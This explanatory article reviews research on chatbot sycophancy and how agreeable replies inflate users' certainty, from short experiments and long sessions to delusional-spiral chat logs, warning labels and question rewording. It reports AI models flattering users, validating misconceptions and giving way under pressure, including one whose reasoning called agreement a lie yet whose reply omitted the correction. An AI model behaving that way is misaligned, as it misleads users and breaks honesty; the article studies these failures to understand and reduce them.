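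Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. The third experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) had 1,183 participants and used models from three companies. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others validated or disagreed without giving any. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the changes in extremity and certainty, and validation for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

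If that holds for business plans, asking a chatbot to tone down its praise would make the conversation less pleasant for the founder but might do little to improve her calibration. For that, she would need to hear the facts the chatbot left out.

These experiments measured certainty, not calibration, because gun control has no agreed right answer. The changes in certainty could be reasonable. Participants did not know their chatbot's instructions, and someone who took it for an honest adviser should become surer when it agrees and less sure when it disagrees. But participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is a sign of selection neglect, because a person who thinks a one-sided source is unbiased has no reason to discount its claims.

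People who talked to agreeable chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This change is easier to call an error, because a short chat about gun control cannot have made them more intelligent. Unless they had underrated themselves before, their self-assessments became less accurate.

The third experiment separates the effect of facts from the effect of praise, but it doesn't separate either from the effect of repetition. A chatbot arguing one side for several turns may repeat itself, and nobody varied how often it did so.

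### Hearing that you were in the right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal disputes, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit post. Other Reddit users had judged the post's author to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

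People who received approval felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The one-point difference in the real disputes could therefore come from approval raising people's conviction, disapproval lowering it, or both.

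The study measured how convinced participants were, but not whether their confidence was calibrated. In the imagined disputes, approval moved people away from the Reddit verdicts, which provide an outside standard. But those verdicts are themselves opinions, and the seven-point ratings are not probabilities. The real disputes had no outside standard, and some of those participants may well have been in the right.

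Participants who imagined a dispute read only one reply, so repetition can't have caused the effect on them. The effect was smaller among people who discussed their own conflicts over eight turns, but this doesn't show that repetition is harmless. These people had lived through the conflicts and knew much more about them than the chatbot did, so they had good reason to be harder to sway.

Whether the reply was warm and human-sounding or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right, which fits the finding that facts matter more than praise. Telling people that the reply came from an AI instead of a person also made no significant difference, even though they said they trusted the AI less. As with the advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest, people reported some distrust but did not correct for it.

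### Mistakes that survive

Researchers can check whether someone has fixed a computer program, but they can rarely check who is right about politics or a personal dispute. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with several planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. The students knew the basics of machine learning but had plenty of misconceptions. Both chatbots received a list of the misconceptions in the student's question, but one had instructions to validate them and the other usually corrected them.

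On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a mistaken question, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several more turns trying to make the code run.

Before and after each session, students rated 12 statements about the program on a scale from −100 (certain it was false) to 100 (certain it was true). The corrective chatbot significantly improved beliefs that started out wrong, but the sycophantic one did not. Neither significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already right. In the number game, too, the agreeable chatbots did most of their harm by leaving mistakes uncorrected.

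The measure Bo and colleagues used can't quite support their conclusion that the corrective chatbot made students better calibrated. It averages the students' confidence, counting it as positive when they are right and negative when they are wrong. A student who judges 60% of the statements correctly would score 4 if she always rated her confidence at 20, and 20 if she always rated it at 100, so she could raise her score by becoming overconfident. Overconfidence would not improve her Brier score, which researchers could calculate from similar ratings if students gave them as probabilities.

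The experiment compares validation with correction, so it tests the content of the replies and can't isolate the effect of repetition. With only 24 participants, it also can only suggest that the sycophantic chatbot did much less damage to students who often used chatbots.

Only seven of the 24 students noticed a difference in how much the chatbots agreed with them. Some blamed themselves for other differences they noticed. One thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because the questions were poor.

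### When confidence rises with every chatbot

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found much less difference between agreeable and independent-minded chatbots. In their opinion study, 200 people each discussed proposals for stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of the same model: an unmodified version, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one instructed to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" version that put accuracy before agreement.

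Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions. People changed their opinion ratings in roughly 37% of discussions, about equally often with each version.

The rise in confidence with every version of the chatbot could be entirely justified, so it doesn't by itself show overconfidence. In the earlier example, the honest source's users went from 60% confidence in the claim to 86% after a yes and 27% after a no, which means 73% confidence that the claim was false. Their average confidence in whichever opinion they then held was 80%, and they were right 80% of the time. Naveed and Fain asked people how confident they were in their opinion "now", so participants who had learned something useful should have given higher ratings, even if they had changed sides.

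The study had no accuracy measure that could show whether the rise in confidence was justified. It also had no control group that discussed something else, so part of the rise may have come from thinking about the proposal or answering the same question twice.

The versions did seem to differ in how often confidence fell.

| Version | Discussions after which confidence fell | Discussions after which the opinion became stronger |
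|---|---|---|
| Objective | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| Unmodified | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9.7% | 26.4% |

After adjusting for other factors, Naveed and Fain estimate that the odds of a fall were about five times as high with the objective version as with the unmodified one. That difference is statistically significant, but the overall test across all four versions fell just short of significance after they corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The strongly sycophantic version also produced nearly three times as many falls as the unmodified one, which is odd because it should have produced the fewest if agreement protects people's confidence.

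Several things could explain why Rathje and colleagues found clear effects on certainty and Naveed and Fain did not. Rathje and colleagues had about five times as many participants in each experiment, and their disagreeable chatbot had instructions to question people's beliefs. Naveed and Fain's objective version was supposed to disagree only when it found a problem, and it may have found few in a moderate opinion about plastic bags. The conversations also averaged only 3.4 exchanges. The unmodified version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, so making it more agreeable may not have changed the conversations much.

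The study also can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of biased content. Each set of instructions changed what the chatbot said and how it said it, and the experiment didn't vary how often the chatbot made the same point.

### How people rate a chatbot that disagrees

The objective version was the most reliable of the four. Naveed and Fain tested the versions on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. At the end, the objective version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. But participants in the opinion study, who saw none of these tests, gave the objective version the lowest ratings. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the unmodified version.

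However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unmodified one. The objective version also had instructions to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement.

Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. Approval also made people more trusting and more willing to return. Participants often called sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair". By contrast, the students who repaired programs found the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they gave the corrective one more credit for suggesting alternatives.

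People may recognise that being challenged is useful and still prefer to avoid it. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful messages, but those whose chatbot validated them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. An unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one. The study measured engagement and enjoyment, so it can't show whether anyone's confidence became more accurate.

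People who trust a chatbot less when it disagrees may dismiss a correct objection, as one of Bo and colleagues' students did. The student believed that a program with only six input features could not be overfitting, which means learning quirks of its training data that don't apply elsewhere. The corrective chatbot said the program was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable, saying it had been wrong about overfitting.

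Disagreement from a chatbot can still be persuasive. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots made people less certain even though people thought the chatbots were biased. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. People argued less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and it persuaded them more. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in arguing with a machine that won't change its own. Arguing also makes people think of more reasons for their original view, which strengthens it.

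Participants argued more when the experimenters told them the AI could be persuaded, and the AI's advantage shrank. This could be a problem with chatbots that give way under pressure. A founder who has learned that her chatbot will give way may argue with its objections until it agrees, and come away with both its agreement and new reasons of her own for opening the shop.

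## What changes in long chat sessions

The founder's evening with the chatbot lasted longer than almost any conversation in those experiments. Over several hours, the chatbot might agree more readily and offer less new evidence, and she might respond differently to the hundredth reply than to the first. Researchers have tested chatbots in long conversations far more often than they have tested the users.

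### Whether the chatbot agrees more

A chatbot's *context* is the text the model reads before it replies, usually including the conversation so far. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real context from 38 students, who each had one continuous conversation with a chatbot over two weeks. The conversations averaged 90 student messages and about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

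Without context, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a student's conversation raised it by 2 to 12 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 25 points for Llama 4 Scout. Adding a memory profile, a short description of the student drawn from the same conversation, raised it by 33 points for Claude, 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45 for Gemini, but made no significant difference for Llama. Neither addition significantly changed the rate for GPT-5.1.

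These figures limit how much a model's approval should raise someone's confidence that she was right. If Gemini sides with 30% of people who are in the wrong, its approval has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.3, or 3.3, which would raise her confidence from 50% to at most 77%. With a memory profile, it sides with about 75% of them, so the ratio is at most 1.33 and the same approval would raise her confidence to at most 57%.

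The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the context. They compared no context with two weeks of it, so their results don't show whether agreement builds up turn by turn.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to draw models into agreeing when they shouldn't, and varied the text that came before each message.

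| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| 32,000 tokens that included personal conversation | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| The profile, then 32,000 technical tokens | +2.42 points |
| The profile, then 32,000 tokens of the user's own conversation | +3.53 points |

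The profile made all 14 models more agreeable, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference. Length alone therefore did not raise agreement on average, but long sessions tend to fill with information about the user. However, Jain and colleagues found that impersonal text made two models more agreeable, Llama by 15 points and Gemini by 9. The Llama result is shaky because the model produced gibberish with 55% of those texts, and the researchers had to exclude them.

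How open the user seemed to disagreement made a bigger difference than the profile. Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. If the founder sounds more settled as the evening goes on, she may get more agreement for that reason alone.

### What happens when the user pushes back

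In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who was wrong and would not give up. The simulated user argued with another model for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time. In one conversation, it insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that they detect metal and still said so at turn 9, but gave in at turn 12. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of the reply.

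The table shows how often each model had asserted the false premise as a general truth by a given turn, across 100 questions.

| Model | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | 20 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |

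The models gave way less often on a second set of 100 questions, which relied on stereotypes. By turn 25, GPT-5.6 Terra had given way on 20% of them and Gemini on 62%.

A running total like this can only rise, so it doesn't show that models become more likely to give way as a conversation continues. GPT-5.6 Terra gave way in 25% of conversations in the first five turns and in 27% of the remaining ones in the next five. In each later block of five turns, the rate was only 11% to 17% of the conversations still going. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate fell from 42% in the first block to 7% in the last. Perhaps the models gave way early on the questions where their confidence was lowest. Either way, a long argument is risky largely because it gives the user more attempts.

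Models can also give in immediately. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models abandoned a significant share of their correct answers about climate, mostly at the first objection.

Repetition without argument seems to have less effect. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which Rodriguez and colleagues repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times to seven older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the statement in 0.08% of its replies, five other models in about 3% or fewer, and GPT-3.5 in 12.3%. The number of statements GPT-3.5 affirmed rose from 3 at the first repetition to 18 at the fiftieth, and it sometimes switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Tang and colleagues counted conversations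 rather than replies, so the two experiments are only roughly comparable.

Together, these results suggest that the effect of a long session depends on its content. A profile or a personal conversation shows a model what the user thinks, while technical text gives it no opinion to agree with. Arguments push the model to abandon a position it has already taken, and emotional appeals were the most effective in Tang and colleagues' tests. The founder's evening conversation is full of personal content from the start, and if she argues when the chatbot objects, she adds pressure as well.

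### Why later replies are not fresh evidence

A chatbot's later replies would add less and less evidence even if its tendency to agree stayed the same throughout the session. From the second turn on, its context includes its own earlier agreement, so the second "yes" is partly a continuation of the first. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude, told the New York Times that in long conversations chatbots can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory, according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025).

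The user's restatements have a similar effect. The founder may first say she thinks demand is strong, and an hour later ask how to price repairs "given the strong demand". Her guess has become an assumption in the question, and a helpful answer about prices will probably build on it. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* (2026) cites work by Fastowski and Kasneci showing that repeated exposure to incorrect information can change a model's initially correct answers. It also cites a 2023 study in which an older model rated repeated statements as more true, much as people do.

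A chatbot's memory feature can carry the user's guess into new sessions. It might save the note "User is opening a bicycle repair shop in an area with strong demand", without recording that the strong demand was only the user's opinion. If a new chat opens by mentioning the strong demand, it can sound as if a second adviser has reached the same conclusion.

A summary of the conversation can mislead her in the same way. Suppose she asks for a one-page business case and gets a tidy document that lists strong local demand as a key advantage. If the chatbot wrote it only from the conversation, then for someone who has already read the conversation,

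P(summary | conversation, claim true) = P(summary | conversation, claim false)

so the summary has a likelihood ratio of 1. It may help her organise her thoughts or notice a gap, but it can't confirm anything in it. The same is true of the saved note.

Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help either. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared how models' confidence changed after a useful hint and after a hint containing no information. Confidence changed significantly in 27 of 40 comparisons with useful hints, and in 18 with empty ones. The confidence models stated in words was especially unreliable and could rise just because the conversation had progressed.

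### One claim through six turns

Suppose the founder starts out 50% confident that enough people near the shop will pay for repairs to keep it open. As before, the chatbot's honest judgment is right 80% of the time and it flatters her half the time, so a first yes has a ratio of 1.5 and an objection has a ratio of 0.25.

1. She says she sees electric bicycles everywhere and asks whether there is enough demand. The chatbot says yes. She already knew about the bicycles, so the only new evidence is the chatbot's opinion.
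2. She asks whether it really thinks so, and it calls demand one of the plan's main strengths. It is repeating itself, so this adds nothing.
3. She asks how many households in her district have claimed the city's rebate on electric bicycles. The chatbot finds the city's page, and when she opens it, the number is higher than she expected. This is new evidence, and suppose it doubles the odds.
4. While discussing prices, the chatbot volunteers that demand may be too thin after all, because most owners take their bicycles back to the dealer. This is new evidence about its honest judgment, and it means that the earlier yeses were flattery.
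5. She replies that all her friends dislike their dealers. The chatbot says that this is an excellent point and that demand looks strong. She knew about her friends before she started, and the chatbot would probably have given way whether or not she was right, so its reversal adds nothing.
6. The next morning she opens a new chat and asks for a summary for the bank. Drawing on its stored memory, the chatbot writes that local demand is "strong and confirmed". There is no new evidence in this.

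| After turn | Confidence the evidence supports | Confidence if she counts every reply as new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 75% | 82% |
| 4 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 33% | 63% |
| 6 | 33% | 72% |

At turn 4 she should discard the first yes and combine the rebate figures with the objection, which gives odds of 2 × 1/4, or 1 to 2. In the last column she keeps counting the old yeses, then lets two more replies reduce the effect of the objection. By the next morning she is more than twice as confident as she should be, even though she weighted every type of reply correctly and only miscounted the replies.

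The reversal at turn 5 would have deserved some weight if she had given the chatbot a good reason to change its answer. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test based on ten-turn everyday conversations, fails a chatbot if it changes its answer because the user insists, or if it keeps its answer when the user brings relevant new facts. Three months of takings from a market stall would qualify as such facts, though she should not then give full weight to both the takings and the chatbot's reaction to them.

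Tang and colleagues' results support treating agreement extracted from a model as nearly worthless. In 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, the written reasoning of models that had given in still contained the correct position, so these models had changed their answers without changing their judgment.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about people in very long conversations. It uses chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm, some obtained through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The average conversation had about 82 messages, but half had 14 or fewer, so much of the contact was spread over many separate chats.

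The researchers defined 28 features that a message might have, such as a user's delusional statement or a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and had a language model label every message. On a sample of 560 judgments, its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It was much less reliable for some features, and agreed with people only slightly more often than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

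Chatbots showed at least one sign of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages according to one figure in the paper, and more than 80% according to another. In 37.5% of messages, they told users that their ideas or actions had great significance. In 36.3%, they restated what the user had said to show that they understood. Counting these restatements as sycophancy makes the total look worse, since good listeners also restate what they hear. They still matter here because each one repeats the user's own opinion from another speaker.

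After a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues note that such topics could make people stay longer, or could come up because people stay longer.

The study can't show how common delusional spirals are, because it included only 19 people, all of whom said they had been harmed and had logs containing signs of delusion. It also can't show that sycophancy caused the harm, because it had no comparison group. If chatbots are just as sycophantic to everyone else, sycophancy doesn't explain why some people spiral and others don't. Some participants may also have become unwell first and talked to a chatbot for longer as a result. The logs are better evidence of what such conversations contain, though most involved GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

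### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the Toronto area with no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a New York Times report republished by DT Next. He had talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, starting with a question about pi prompted by his eight-year-old son's interest in the number.

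As a careful person might, Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for a reality check. Times reporters Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman found that he asked more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him every time. By the fiftieth time, ChatGPT's earlier reassurances were part of the conversation he was asking it to check, so another one gave him almost no new evidence.

According to a summary of Hill and Freedman's *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025), his delusion ended after he consulted Google's Gemini. One answer from a different source changed his mind after dozens from the same source had made him more confident. The arithmetic supports consulting a different source, but one case can't show how often a second chatbot would help.

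Brooks's story and the chat-log study are not independent evidence. Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping to connect them with participants, some of whom had already appeared in press reports.

### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each lasting 7 to 20 turns, about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, so that uncritical approval could do harm.

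Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were not significantly more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, but they were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. This suggests that some of the differences in earlier experiments, which often compared agreement with disagreement, came from disagreement making people less sure. The sycophantic chatbot also did not lead people to rate themselves further above the average person, an effect Rathje and colleagues had found after a single chat.

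This is the best evidence against the idea that months of flattery gradually make people surer of everything. It applies less to the founder, because the experiment left out most of what makes her situation risky. The experiment reset the chatbot's history after every conversation, so that history never included its agreement from earlier sessions. Participants picked a topic for each session from a list of 16, and the experiment didn't track their confidence in any one claim across sessions. There was also no right answer to compare the ratings with.

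People did feel increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and they were more inclined to act on its advice than people who used the other chatbots. By the end, they were almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt less need to discuss the matter further and expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. Ibrahim and colleagues were studying relationships, but feeling less need for further discussion could also affect calibration. If the founder feels she has already talked the plan through, she may never ask the accountant, whose opinion would have been more useful than another evening of chat.

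### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tracked people's confidence in one checkable claim after every turn of a long conversation. Batista and Griffiths came closest, with three rounds of ratings. The discussions in Naveed and Fain's study were about as short. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes, then made a decision. The 100-round conversations in Chandra and colleagues' study were simulated, and the tests with 25 turns or 32,000 tokens measured only the chatbot's behavior.

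We therefore don't know how the founder's confidence would change between the fourth reply and the hundredth. It might level off early, as it should if she realises that the chatbot is repeating itself. Most of the damage would then occur in the first few minutes, and the short experiments would already have measured it. It might instead keep rising, as it would if she treated every reply as new evidence, and then the short experiments would badly understate the problem. Her confidence could also fall as she got bored or suspicious.

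To measure how confidence changes over a long chat, researchers could have a chatbot repeat one judgment over 30 or more turns and ask people how confident they are after every reply. A second version could run over several days, with the chatbot's memory switched on for half of the participants. Existing evidence suggests that memory makes some chatbots much more agreeable, but nobody seems to have measured how that affects users' confidence.

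## What users can do, and what has been tested

The simplest remedy, and the one researchers have tested most, is to tell people that chatbots flatter them. However, the main trials did not measure whether people ended up calibrated.

### Warning labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone used GPT-4o with the same instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. A control group saw no label, while the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third gave the same warning and added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

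The table shows how each label changed people's ratings, in standard deviations, compared with no label. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | AI disclosure only | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | no clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
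| Likelihood of using it again | no clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two explicit warnings made people think less of the chatbot but did not reliably change how right they felt. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people see a sycophantic chatbot and how much it influences them. The evidence for that gap is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The changes of −0.08 and −0.09 in feeling right are nearly as large as the statistically significant −0.11 for objectivity. The researchers had also decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15. For feeling right, the intervals for both explicit warnings include larger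 improvements than that, so a small benefit is still possible.

The effect would be small, though. If ratings of feeling right have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, even an effect of 0.20 standard deviations would be 0.3 points. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiment with real disputes, ratings after approval and after disapproval differed by about one point.

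Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and no label changed how understood they felt. People may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. A label may also make people wrongly think they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more. Another possible reason is that the labels, like the advisers' disclosures, didn't tell people how much to discount.

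The experiment had no group with an impartial chatbot and no ratings from before the conversation, so it can't show how much influence there was for a label to remove. It also tested only one model, now an old one, on disputes with no agreed right answer. It therefore can't show whether a label made anyone's opinion more accurate, or whether the same label would make people dismiss honest advice.

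According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) also found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused in political discussions.

### A warning that worked better

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a clearer effect from a warning. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%). It did not significantly lower general trust in generative AI. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference.

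This chatbot argued against the participant's view, unless that view was near the middle of the scale. The warning therefore gave most people a reason to keep their opinion. A warning about flattery gives people a reason to doubt their opinion, and they tend to be less sceptical when doubt is unwelcome, so this kind of warning is harder to make effective.

The two results may also be more similar than they seem. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced attitude change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. If attitudes on that scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect is 0.08 standard deviations, the same as the flattery warning's effect on feeling right. Orchinik and Rand were better able to detect such a small effect because they asked about people's attitudes before and after the conversation. They didn't measure accuracy either, so their warning may have led some people to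 resist good arguments.

The timing of a warning may matter more than its wording. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from manipulative tactics in chatbot conversations. One just-in-time alert made people comply with the tactics less often, even though they reported no greater awareness of manipulation. Awareness without an alert may not help much. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, some participants listed sycophancy as a downside of AI before they began, yet an ordinary chat affected the polarisation of their decisions about as much as everyone else's. The experimenters didn't assign people to these two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

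### Disclosure laws and short lessons

Ibrahim and colleagues write that recent legislative proposals have focused on a plain AI disclosure, citing California's Senate Bill 243, which concerns companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, which would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. In the experiment, this disclosure was the weakest of the three labels, with no detectable effect on any measure.

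That is unsurprising, since the participants presumably already knew they were talking to a chatbot. A disclosure could still help a child who has started to think a companion chatbot is a person. But a disclosure gives the founder no information about how often the chatbot approves of bad plans, so she has no reason to change the likelihood ratio of its approval.

A short lesson could explain more than a banner, but it can also teach people to distrust everything. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. Estonian high-school students took about four minutes to read it. The 36 students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

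| | Followed wrong suggestions | Ignored right suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Students who read the lesson | 48.7% | 36.8% |
| Students who read a short introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |

The difference in following wrong suggestions could easily be chance, but the difference in ignoring right ones was statistically significant. Across both kinds of puzzle, students who read the lesson chose correctly whether to follow ChatGPT 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. The lesson seems to have made students less willing to follow ChatGPT without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this study to support the idea that a false sense of understanding increases reliance on AI, but the students who read the lesson relied on it less.

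The estimates are rough because there were so few students, and the suggestions were mistaken rather than flattering. A study by Peters and Scharlau had a similar result. According to TRR 318, a German research centre, they asked people to classify images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

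### Asking instead of telling

A user can also change how a message is worded. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much wording affects sycophancy. It used 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model turned each question into ten statements, ranging from plain claims to ones that included "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 questions and statements ten times, and two models graded every reply for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

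Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. Scores were also higher when the user sounded more certain, and higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". Most replies were still only mildly sycophantic, with a median score of 1 across all the tests.

Dubois and colleagues then tested whether an instruction could do the same. They report the effects as coefficients from a statistical model. The table converts these coefficients to show how much each change reduced the odds that a reply would score above any given level of sycophancy.

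| Change | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| The model restates "I believe" as "the user believes" | Divided by 1.3 |
| The model has instructions not to be sycophantic | Divided by 1.9 |
| The model restates the message as a question, then answers it | Divided by 2.6 |
| A second model restates it, and the first sees only the question | Divided by 5.4 |

The last method probably works best because the model that answers never receives the user's opinion. A user can do this by hand by rewriting her message as a question before sending it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* recommends that general readers ask "Is X true?" instead of stating a belief. A user can also save an instruction in the chatbot's settings to restate her messages as questions before answering. Plain instructions to disagree may sometimes work better than they did here. Lee reports that in a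 Georgia Tech simulation, telling chatbots not to simply agree cut the replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

*Ask Don't Tell* measured only the models' replies and involved no users, so it can't show whether anyone's confidence became more accurate. Part of the difference in sycophancy comes from the wording itself, because a neutral question contains no opinion for a reply to agree with. The questions also had no right answers, so a less sycophantic reply was not necessarily more accurate.

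Stating an opinion can raise a model's agreement even when the user follows it with a question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 choices, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only yes or no as a reply. When the question was "Is Luna the better choice?", the answer was yes 48% of the time. Putting "I've settled on Luna" before a question like this raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

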